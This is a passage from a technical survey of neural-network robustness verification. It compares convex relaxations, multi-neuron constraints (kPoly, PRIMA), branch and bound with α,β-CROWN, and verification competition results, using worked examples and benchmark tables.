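| MNIST MLP-A | certified (SDP) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |
| MNIST CNN-B, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | certified | 6,244 | 371 | 7.1 | 22.4 s |
| MNIST CNN-A | PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| CIFAR-10 RES | certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 s |

The residual network has more than six times as many unstable neurons as MLP-A, but the average image took a twentieth of the time. What matters is how often the solver has to branch. On the residual network, it explored no nodes at all for at least half the images, and at most three for 95% of them. On MLP-A, one image in ten needed more than 17,000. MLP-A was also the only network in the table for which the bounds never ruled out a class in advance. (The residual network misclassifies 72.93% of unaltered images,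 and each of these is its own counterexample. If the average includes them, it makes the network look easier than it is.)

The unstable neurons are still less than 2% of the residual network's ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the training. Training a network to resist small changes discourages its ReLUs from switching within the box, and certified training also favors bounds that prove they don't switch. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the PGD-trained version of CNN-A has more than four times as many unstable neurons as the certified version, which has the same architecture, and took nearly 40 times as long to verify. The benefit can also depend on the radius used in training. In the certified version, the number of unstable neurons rises sharply once the verification radius exceeds 0.102.

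The network with over 100,000 ReLUs had been trained in a way that made most of them stable. The only ordinarily trained networks in these experiments had 40 and 60 ReLUs.

Simplifying a network after training can also help. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of MLP-A's first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero and rescaled the rest, the undecided share fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, while ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) then trained networks explicitly for ReLU stability, which sped up verification by 4 to 13 times on top of the gain from sparse weights.

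The compact encoding alone is no longer enough to verify networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the leading verifiers now combine branch and bound with fast bound propagation of the kind CROWN introduced.

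## Tighter relaxations and what they cost

Several relaxations lie between DeepPoly and the exact mixed-integer program. They never fix a ReLU as active or inactive, but they keep more constraints on its output than DeepPoly's two lines. This excludes more impossible values and takes more time. On the small network, where the true maximum of $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ is 2, the bounds compare as follows:

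| Method | What it keeps about the ReLUs | Upper bound on $x_7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | two numbers per neuron | 4 |
| DeepPoly | one lower and one upper line per neuron | 3 |
| Linear programming over triangles | both lower lines and the upper line | 3 |
| One neuron bounded from all its inputs | several upper bounds per neuron | 2 |
| Two neurons bounded together | an upper bound on $x_5$ and $x_6$ jointly | 2 |
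| Mixed-integer program | the exact graph of each ReLU | 2 |

The last three rows are tight enough to prove that $x_7$ never exceeds 2.5, which DeepPoly could not.

### Linear programming over triangles

A linear-programming verifier relaxes the mixed-integer program by describing each unstable ReLU with a triangle, then solves the relaxation. The strongest form first uses linear programming to compute $l$ and $u$ for every neuron, layer by layer, which makes each triangle as small as possible.

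Unlike DeepPoly, the solver can combine both lower lines of a triangle. For example, $x_5 - \tfrac12 x_3$ equals $\tfrac12 |x_3|$, so it is never negative. With $x_3$ in $[-2, 2]$, either lower line alone gives a lower bound of $-1$. The solver can add half of $x_5 \ge 0$ to half of $x_5 \ge x_3$, which gives the exact minimum of 0. The upper bound on $x_7$ uses only the upper lines, so the solver gets the same bound as DeepPoly there.

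### The single-neuron barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a method can't do better than this linear program if it replaces each ReLU with a convex region that depends only on that neuron's pre-activation value. The triangle is the smallest such region. Interval arithmetic, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all use larger ones, so they are all subject to this limit, which is called the single-neuron barrier.

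Dual methods attach a multiplier to each constraint and get a valid bound from any choice of multipliers, so they work on the original problem without relaxing the ReLUs first. However, Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound these methods can give is the same as the linear program's. Their result does not cover semidefinite relaxations, the stronger mixed-integer formulations of Anderson and colleagues, or branch and bound.

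This barrier would matter little if the linear program were nearly exact. To test whether it is, Salman and colleagues solved the program in its strongest form on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years across their experiments. They compared it with PGD attacks, with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues (limited to an hour), and with a fast method that bounds the output greedily, much as back-substitution does. The networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The percentages are shares of the MNIST test set and include images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

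| Training | $\epsilon$ | Attack succeeds | Not proved by mixed-integer program | Not proved by linear program | Not proved by greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

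In the first row, solving the linear program exactly closed only about a third of the gap between the greedy method and the attack. Much of the remaining gap comes from the looseness of the linear relaxation rather than from counterexamples that the attack missed, because at least 12.9% of all test images were proved robust by the mixed-integer verifier but not by the linear program. The gap in the last row is much smaller because certified training had minimised a bound from the same kind of relaxation.

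Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded with the largest at which they could prove robustness with the linear program. On the MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the first was 1.5 to 5 times the second. This evidence is weaker because it rests on ten images per dataset and the exact distances are unknown.

The triangle is loose partly because it is computed from $l$ and $u$ alone. It leaves out the individual inputs that add up to the pre-activation value and the relationships between that value and the other pre-activation values in the same layer. Researchers have used both kinds of information to overcome the barrier.

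### Bounding one neuron from all its inputs

A ReLU with $n$ inputs computes $y = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$. The triangle treats $w \cdot x + b$ as a single number, although the verifier also has limits $L_i \le x_i \le U_i$ on each input. Anderson and colleagues used these limits to build a mixed-integer formulation whose linear relaxation is the smallest convex set containing every pair $(x, y)$ the neuron can produce. This formulation needs an extra variable per neuron, which back-substitution cannot easily handle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) described the same set using only $x$ and $y$.

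The lower bounds are still $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge w \cdot x + b$, but there are now many upper bounds. If all weights are positive, each has the form

$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i (x_i - L_i) \;+\; \frac{\ell(I)}{U_h - L_h}\,(x_h - L_h),$$

where $I$ is a set of inputs, $h$ is one further input, and $\ell(I)$ is the pre-activation value when the inputs in $I$ are at their lower limits and all others at their upper limits. The set must be large enough that lowering $h$ as well would turn the neuron off, so $\ell(I) \ge 0$ and $\ell(I \cup \{h\}) < 0$. For a negative weight, the two limits of that input swap places.

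For $x_5 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ this gives two upper bounds, $x_5 \le 1 + x_1$ and $x_5 \le 1 + x_2$. Their average is the triangle's upper line, $x_5 \le \tfrac12 x_3 + 1$, so together they are at least as tight. For $x_6 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ the bounds are $x_6 \le 1 + x_1$ and $x_6 \le 1 - x_2$. Adding one bound for each neuron gives

$$x_7 = x_5 + x_6 \;\le\; (1 + x_2) + (1 - x_2) = 2,$$

which is the exact maximum.

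The gain over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the network computes $x_5 = 0$. The triangle allows values up to 1 there, but $x_5 \le 1 + x_2$ allows only 0. For a neuron that adds up $n$ inputs with range $[-1, 1]$, when half are at $1$ and half at $-1$, the triangle allows values up to $n/2$ and the new bounds still allow only 0.

With 100 inputs, there may be as many as $5 \times 10^{30}$ upper bounds, so a verifier cannot list them all. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that, given a point, an algorithm can instead find its most violated bound in time proportional to $n$. A simpler version, which takes slightly longer, sorts the inputs by how far each lies above its lower limit relative to its range, then adds them to $I$ in that order until the next input, $h$, would make $\ell(I)$ negative.

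They built two verifiers that use this search. To compute each bound, OptC2V solves the linear program over triangles, adds the most violated upper-bound inequality for every earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V keeps DeepPoly's back-substitution, with one lower and one upper line per ReLU, but replaces upper lines that turn out to be loose.

On the small network, FastC2V would start with DeepPoly's bound $x_7 \le x_1 + 2$, which reaches 3 at $(1, 0)$. At that point, the upper lines give 1.5 for both $x_5$ and $x_6$, while the search would find that $x_5 \le 1 + x_2$ and $x_6 \le 1 - x_2$ give only 1 each. A second back-substitution with these two lines would lower the bound on $x_7$ to 2. The starting bound also reaches 3 at $(1, 1)$. From there, the search would replace only the line for $x_6$, and the bound would stay at 3 until another round replaced the line for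 $x_5$.

The method loses precision in deeper layers because it treats the set of possible inputs to each neuron as a box. The inputs to the second layer, $x_5$ and $x_6$, each lie in $[0, 2]$, so the box includes the point $(2, 2)$, which the network never produces.

### Bounding several neurons together

In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) instead looked for constraints that link several ReLUs in the same layer. On the small network, such a constraint follows from the identity $2\max(0, x) - x = |x|$. The two pre-activation values satisfy

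$$|x_3| + |x_4| = |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2| = 2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \le 2,$$

so

$$2x_5 + 2x_6 - x_3 - x_4 = |x_3| + |x_4| \le 2, \qquad x_5 + x_6 \;\le\; 1 + \tfrac12(x_3 + x_4) = 1 + x_1 \le 2.$$

Adding the upper lines of the two separate triangles gives the same left-hand side but a limit of 4 instead of 2, so the triangles allow $x_5 + x_6$ to reach 3.

The improvement depends on the link between $x_3$ and $x_4$. A verifier given only the bounds $[-2, 2]$ for each would have to allow $x_3 = x_4 = 2$, and therefore $x_5 + x_6 = 4$. Over that square, the smallest convex set for the pair of ReLUs is the two triangles combined, so bounding them together would add nothing. The linear program improves 4 to 3 because it includes the equation $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1$, but the upper lines of its triangles are drawn without using that equation.

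The verifier kPoly automates this reasoning for groups of $k$ neurons. It first uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the group's pre-activation values with coefficients $-1$, 0 or 1. There are $3^k - 1$ such bounds, or eight for a pair. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, they cut the square down to a diamond with corners $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$. kPoly then divides this region into $2^k$ pieces according to the signs of the values. Every ReLU is linear on each piece, so kPoly can describe the outputs there exactly. Finally, it computes the smallest convex set containing all the pieces.

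In the example, the corners of the pieces are the diamond's four corners and its centre. Adding the coordinates $x_5$ and $x_6$ turns these into five points in four dimensions. Five inequalities describe the smallest convex set containing them: $x_5 \ge 0$, $x_5 \ge x_3$, $x_6 \ge 0$, $x_6 \ge x_4$ and the joint constraint above.

This last step, computing a convex hull, limits the size of the groups. The computation grows exponentially with $k$ in the worst case, so kPoly mostly uses groups of two or three. Even with groups this small, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues found much tighter bounds on a deep MNIST network with layers of 200 neurons. The volume of the box containing the ten output scores fell from $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ with separate triangles to $5.1 \times 10^7$ with pairs and $3.0 \times 10^5$ with triples. Because the box has ten dimensions, its sides are on average about eight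 times shorter with triples than with separate triangles.

In a smaller test on the first 100 images for a convolutional MNIST network, kPoly proved 20 robust with separate triangles and 35 with joint constraints. It still proved 34 when the groups were chosen at random instead of by the size of their triangles, so having joint constraints mattered much more in this test than choosing the groups well.

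### How PRIMA handles more groups

kPoly puts neurons into mostly disjoint groups, so it misses links between neurons in different groups. If $A$ and $B$ form one pair and $C$ and $D$ another, for example, no constraint connects $B$ and $C$ directly. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, let the groups overlap and computed each one faster.

PRIMA follows the same steps as kPoly but approximates the convex hull. After dividing a group's region by sign, it merges neighbouring pieces two at a time and adds one output variable with each merge, so most of the hull computations involve few dimensions. The approximation is sound because the result always contains the exact hull. For a group of four ReLUs, PRIMA's computation takes less than 50 milliseconds, compared with several minutes for the standard one.

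Müller and colleagues found that it was best to use this speed to process many small groups of neurons instead of a few large ones, and they used groups of three throughout. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022 version) explains that many small overlapping groups capture most of the dependencies in a layer. Considering all neurons at once would give the best convex set, but that computation is exponential in the width of the layer.

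The approximate hull also extends the method to sigmoid and tanh, where computing the exact hull can take minutes for a single triple of neurons. PRIMA splits each neuron's range in two and bounds the curve separately on each part. On one tanh network it verified 52 of 100 images, compared with 18 for DeepPoly, and on one sigmoid network it verified 73, compared with 43. PRIMA took about 183 seconds per image on the tanh network and 267 on the sigmoid network, while DeepPoly took a second or less.

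### The comparison on ERAN networks

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their verifiers on networks from the ERAN collection. They used the same radii and images as the kPoly evaluation, taking the first 1,000 test images and leaving out those that the network misclassifies. The table below gives the number of images each method proved robust. The kPoly column comes from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, and the PRIMA column from Müller and colleagues. The last column counts the images for which gradient-based attacks found no counterexample.

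| Network | $\epsilon$ | Correct | DeepPoly | Linear program | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 0.026 | 947 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 428 | 820 |
| MNIST 6x200 | 0.015 | 972 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 690 | 901 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
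| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 929 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 630 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 446 | 482 |

PRIMA's results can be compared with these because Müller and colleagues report the same radius, number of correctly classified images and upper bound from attacks, as well as the same counts for kPoly and OptC2V. They use a different name for the first network, 5x100, because it has only five hidden layers.

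Time per image, in seconds, shows what the extra proofs cost. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran these four methods on the same processor, without parallelising the bounds within a layer:

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Linear program | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 50.5 | 136.7 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 5.6 | 57.2 | 2,824.7 | 3,450.7 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 7.4 | 16.3 | 24.9 | 102.0 |

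On 9x200, the linear program took about 500 times as long as DeepPoly and proved only 48 more images. FastC2V proved 85 more than the linear program in a fiftieth of its time. No method that relaxes each ReLU from its own pre-activation value alone can prove more than the linear program, so none could have matched FastC2V here, however long it ran. The stronger upper bounds are worth adding to a verifier that already solves linear programs, since OptC2V took only 22% longer than the linear program on this network and proved 72% more images.

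ConvBig, the exception to FastC2V's advantage, is also the only network in the table trained with DiffAI. That training probably explains why the linear program was so fast on it despite its 34,688 neurons. The counts for ConvBig are also less certain, because Singh, Ganvir and colleagues report 711 proofs for DeepPoly at the same radius, compared with 652 in the later test. If 711 is correct, FastC2V's 691 proofs are not an improvement.

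kPoly and OptC2V are close, and each wins on some networks. The comparison favors kPoly slightly on the fully connected ones, where both kPoly and PRIMA also use an exact mixed-integer encoding for the second ReLU layer, so joint constraints do not account for all of their proofs. PRIMA shares this feature with kPoly, which makes its gain of 59 to 118 images on those four networks better evidence that more groups help.

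Even PRIMA leaves many images undecided on ordinarily trained networks. On 6x100, 332 of the 960 correctly classified images, more than a third, have neither a proof nor a counterexample. At PRIMA's reported 159 seconds per image, analysing all 960 would take about 42 hours. DeepPoly would take about five minutes, based on the 0.3 seconds per image that Singh, Ganvir and colleagues report for this network.

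One way to reduce computation is to use joint constraints only where they are likely to help. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) selects a small set of neurons for these constraints, using the heuristics that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split, because those heuristics target neurons with loose bounds. All other neurons keep ordinary linear bounds with adjustable slopes. On fully connected MNIST networks, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more queries in 17% less time. The baseline was Marabou's existing bound tightening, so the result does not show how the method compares with PRIMA.

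### What joint constraints can and cannot express

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sets computation limits aside and studies which functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, such a network exists for every convex function under DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, and for every function, convex or not, under joint constraints, which need only a single layer. With two variables, the triangle relaxation fails even on the maximum of the two inputs, whatever network computes it.

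Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) work through one such network in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The network computes $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs in $[0, 1]$. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. kPoly's constraints do not help because the network has only one unstable neuron, so there is no other to group it with. Bounding that neuron using both inputs does help, since $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$ gives an upper bound of exactly 1. So neither approach makes the other unnecessary.

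Mao and colleagues then prove that joint constraints have a barrier of their own. They consider the strongest possible relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which computes the exact convex hull for the whole layer. In their example, a first layer with two ReLUs produces outputs $(u_1, u_2)$ that fill the triangle $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$ and two line segments, from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ and from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$. The rest of the network computes

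$$|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

which is at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce. But any convex set that contains both $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ also contains the midpoint $(1, 1)$, where the value is 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant makes the error as large as one likes.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem in general. Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them still fails on some network, because adding layers that copy their input can put the two critical parts too far apart to share a constraint. They also checked their proofs by computer in the Lean proof language.

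The same work shows that joint constraints are more powerful than separate ones in principle. Every continuous piecewise linear function, in any number of variables, can be represented by a ReLU network for which the strongest one-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. The proof uses those bounds to build the network, so it gives no practical way to compute them.

For an already trained network, the remedy is to divide the input region until each part stays convex through every layer. In the example, the convex set contains $(1, 1)$ only because it has to cover both segments. If the verifier splits on both ReLUs of the first layer, the triangle and the two segments fall into different cases. Each is convex, and the lowest bound over all the cases is exactly 1.

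## Branch and bound with fast linear bounds

Splitting on neurons can remove the error of any relaxation, but a mixed-integer solver must solve a linear program for every case it creates. Newer complete verifiers split in the same way but bound each case with DeepPoly-style back-substitution, which a graphics processor can run on many cases at once. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how to do this without any linear programs. Their method is the core of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP that year.

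### One round of the search

The verifier keeps a list of open cases. Each case is the original box plus a record of which ReLUs the search has declared active or inactive. At the start there is one case, with nothing declared. The verifier then takes a batch of open cases and works through these steps:

1. **Choose a neuron.** In each case it picks an unstable neuron. A rule called BaBSR ranks the neurons by a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the few best candidates from that ranking, computes the bounds that each split would really give, and picks the best.
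2. **Split.** It replaces the case with two, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Neither needs a relaxation for that neuron any more.
3. **Recompute the bounds.** Back-substitution gives a new lower limit on the margin by which the property holds in each case.
4. **Discard settled cases.** A case with a positive lower limit is proved. A case whose declarations contradict each other contains no inputs. All others go back on the list.
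5. **Look for a counterexample.** Back-substitution ends in a linear expression in the inputs, so the verifier can take the input where that expression is lowest and run the network on it. Most tools also run a gradient attack, often before the search begins.

The property is proved once the list is empty. To check whether $x_7$ is always at most 2.5, this search visits the same five cases as the mixed-integer solver and finds the same bounds, using one substitution per case instead of a solver.

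### Choosing the slopes with α-CROWN

DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU from below by a line $\alpha x$ and sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, whichever gives the relaxation the smaller area, regardless of the property being verified. α-CROWN instead lets each $\alpha$ vary between 0 and 1 and uses the gradient of the bound with respect to these slopes to adjust them and tighten the bound. Every value in the range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps without losing soundness.

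On the small network, the lower bound on $x_7$ is

$$x_7 \;\ge\; \alpha_5 x_3 + \alpha_6 x_4 \;\ge\; -2\max(\alpha_5, \alpha_6).$$

CROWN breaks ties in favor of slope 1, so its bound starts at $-2$, which is too low to prove that $x_{11}$ exceeds $x_{12}$. Lowering both slopes to 0 raises the bound to 0, which is enough.

Sometimes the best slope lies in between. The lower bound on $x_5 - \tfrac12 x_3$ is $-2\,|\alpha - \tfrac12|$, so $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives the exact minimum of 0, which previously required a linear program to find.

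The pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$ of the hidden neurons also come from back-substitution, so the verifier can optimise slopes for them too. Using a separate set of slopes to bound each hidden neuron would require on the order of $L^2 d^2$ variables in a network with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons. Wang and colleagues let the neurons in a layer share one set, which reduces this to $L^2 d$. Tighter $l$ and $u$ shrink the triangles, so the final bound can be tighter than one from a linear program with $l$ and $u$ fixed in advance.

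### Adding the split constraints with β-CROWN

Declaring a neuron active changes its lines and also excludes every input that would make it inactive. Plain back-substitution uses the new lines but ignores the exclusion, and this can make a bound worse than it was before the split. Take the lower bound on $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$, which DeepPoly puts at 0. In the case $x_3 \ge 0$, the ReLU gives $x_5 = x_3$, so

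$$x_7 \;\ge\; x_3 \;=\; x_1 + x_2 \;\ge\; -2.$$

The bound of $-2$ comes from the input $(-1,-1)$, where $x_3$ is negative, so that input does not belong to this case at all.

β-CROWN brings the constraint back through a multiplier. Within the case, $\beta x_3$ is never negative for $\beta \ge 0$, so subtracting it can only lower the expression, and what remains is still a valid lower bound:

$$x_7 \;\ge\; x_3 - \beta x_3 \;=\; (1-\beta)(x_1 + x_2) \;\ge\; -2\,|1-\beta|.$$

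At $\beta = 0$ this is $-2$, as before, and at $\beta = 1$ it is 0. The verifier finds good multipliers with the same gradient steps it uses for the slopes.

In a full network, the change to CROWN is a single term. Where CROWN passes a row of coefficients $c$ back through a layer as $(c \odot \omega)W^{(k)}$, β-CROWN computes

$$c' = (c \odot \omega + \beta \odot s)\,W^{(k)},$$

with $s_i = -1$ if the search has declared neuron $i$ active, $+1$ if it has declared it inactive, and 0 if it has not split on it. For fixed multipliers, the computation grows with the size of the network in the same way as CROWN's.

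Wang and colleagues prove that, with $l$ and $u$ fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the optimum of the linear program over triangles with the same split constraints. In practice the verifier takes only a few gradient steps, so its bound may fall short of that optimum.

The multipliers also reveal contradictory cases. Suppose an input $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the search has declared $\max(0, x - 0.5)$ active and $\max(0, x - 0.2)$ inactive. No $x$ satisfies both. With equal multipliers, the two constraints add

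$$\beta(0.5 - x) + \beta(x - 0.2) = 0.3\,\beta$$

to the lower bound, which grows without limit as $\beta$ increases, so the verifier can discard the case. CROWN alone cannot detect this. An earlier verifier that combined CROWN with splitting therefore still needed a linear-programming solver to be complete. β-CROWN with splitting is complete by itself on ReLU networks, since no relaxation is left once the search has split every unstable neuron.

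### When many weak bounds win

For the same $l$ and $u$, a linear program bounds each case at least as tightly as β-CROWN does, so branch and bound with β-CROWN can need more cases. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. The table shows means for two of the networks. The verifiers in the first four rows differ mainly in how they bound a case, and the fifth also uses a different splitting rule.

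| Bound for each case | Base: time | Base: cases | Base: timed out | Deep: time | Deep: cases | Deep: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program over triangles | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Tighter relaxation (Active Set) | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% | 190 s | 2,492 | 2% |
| CROWN, ignoring split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
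| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On Base, the linear-programming verifier spent about 2.3 seconds per case, while β-CROWN with the same splitting rule spent less than half a millisecond, a ratio of roughly 5,000. Part of that ratio reflects hardware, because the times for the other methods come from their own publications. A search tree doubles with each level, and $2^{12}$ is about 4,000, so the faster method can search about 12 more levels in the same time. Fast, weak bounds are therefore faster overall when a tighter relaxation would save fewer than about 12 splits along a typical branch. If it would save 30, running the weak bounds on a graphics processor would not make up the difference.

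The Active Set verifier in the table also runs on a graphics processor, but it uses a tighter relaxation that bounds each ReLU from all its inputs, like that of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. On Base, it explored a fortieth as many cases as β-CROWN with BaBSR and timed out on nearly as few properties, 7% compared with 6%. According to Bak and colleagues, OVAL, another verifier in the 2021 competition, used β-CROWN's bounds by default and the tighter relaxation for harder properties.

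The averages also combine very different run times. If a timeout counts as the full hour, the six timeouts on Base account for 216 of the 226 seconds that β-CROWN with BaBSR averages there. The other 94 properties took about 11 seconds each on average. This kind of search tends either to finish quickly or to keep doubling its subproblems until time runs out.

Against incomplete verifiers the gain is large. The next table continues the comparison on ERAN networks, with the same 1,000 images and radii.

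| Network | PRIMA proved | β-CROWN proved | PRIMA time | β-CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 510 | 699 | 159 s | 102 s |
| MNIST 9x100 | 428 | 620 | 301 s | 103 s |
| MNIST 6x200 | 690 | 774 | 224 s | 86 s |
| MNIST 9x200 | 624 | 735 | 395 s | 95 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 775 | 793 | 11 s | 3.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 446 | 463 | 13 s | 6.8 s |

On the 6x100 network, PRIMA left 332 images with neither a proof nor a counterexample, and β-CROWN left 143. Each case in β-CROWN's search is still subject to the single-neuron barrier, but the search as a whole is not, because every split removes one relaxation.

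However, the results in the first four rows reflect mixed-integer programming as well as weak bounds. On those small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues first used 80% of the time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened $l$ and $u$ for some hidden neurons, because they had found that this helped.

Splitting also leaves many cases undecided on networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly proved robustness for 21.5% of 200 test images, PRIMA for 38% and β-CROWN, which uses splitting, for 46.5%. The attack failed on 65% of the images, so β-CROWN left 18.5% undecided.

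Verifiers can still time out on networks trained to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues describe six recent networks of this kind, on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties. It timed out on 5% of the properties overall. The rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, but only 1.3% for the same architecture trained and tested at 8/255.

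### Adding joint constraints to the search

A verifier can also tighten each bound while keeping the fast propagation. MN-BaB, a complete verifier from ETH Zurich, does this by adding PRIMA's joint constraints to the search. As with split constraints, each joint constraint gets a multiplier, which the gradient steps adjust.

On the small network, the joint constraint on the first two ReLUs is $2x_5 + 2x_6 - x_3 - x_4 \le 2$. Subtracting a non-positive quantity can only raise an upper bound, so for any $\gamma \ge 0$

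$$x_7 \;\le\; x_5 + x_6 - \gamma\,(2x_5 + 2x_6 - x_3 - x_4 - 2).$$

For $\gamma$ up to $\tfrac12$, replacing $x_5$ and $x_6$ by their upper lines turns the right-hand side into $x_1 + 2 - 2\gamma$, which is at most $3 - 2\gamma$. This bound equals DeepPoly's 3 at $\gamma = 0$ and falls to 2 at $\gamma = \tfrac12$, so the verifier proves that $x_7$ never exceeds 2.5 by checking one case instead of five.

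Joint constraints found for the whole box stay valid in every later case, because each case contains only some of the box's inputs, so the verifier can compute them once and reuse them. But they add multipliers to optimise in every bound, so the search processes fewer cases per second. Joint constraints are worth adding when they make the search tree shallow enough to offset this slowdown.

α,β-CROWN has since adopted a related idea. By 2026 it also used cutting planes, extra linear inequalities that exclude points the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce, and it inferred some of them from its own branch-and-bound search.

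### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead, as Scepter did for controllers. Input splitting needs no multipliers and works for any activation function that has linear bounds. It also tightens the bounds on all neurons at once, whereas splitting a neuron removes the error only at that neuron.

A simple rule for choosing where to cut is to multiply each input's coefficient in the final linear bound by the width of its interval, then halve the interval of the input with the largest product. In the bound $x_7 \le x_1 + 2$, the coefficient of $x_2$ is 0, so the rule cuts $x_1$. The half with $x_1 \le 0$ has a bound of 4/3. The other half has a bound of 8/3, which is still above 2.5, and cutting $x_1$ again at 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The bounds on all three boxes are now below 2.5, which proves that $x_7 < 2.5$ without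 cutting $x_2$.

If a property holds with a positive margin, repeatedly halving the input boxes eventually proves it, because the bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink. If the margin is zero, the halving may never end. Splitting on ReLU neurons instead always ends, because a network has finitely many of them.

Several verifiers can use both kinds of split. In 2021, OVAL could switch to input splitting on small inputs. PyRAT, an abstract interpreter from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both together. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a third verifier, Vibecheck, each decided all 186 instances in less than two minutes per instance.

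### Competition results since 2021

In 2021, α,β-CROWN came first with 779.7 points. VeriNet, which combined branch and bound with linear programming, came second with 705.0. ERAN and OVAL shared third place because their order depended on how the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time. ERAN led 643.4 to 581.8 under one method, and OVAL led 582.0 to 581.1 under the other.

The α,β-CROWN team kept its lead with a fourth consecutive win (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Eight teams competed in 2025, fewer than in 2021, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner and colleagues write that the best tools in 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

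Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. ERAN, OVAL and VeriNet were not among them. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Decided | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
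| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
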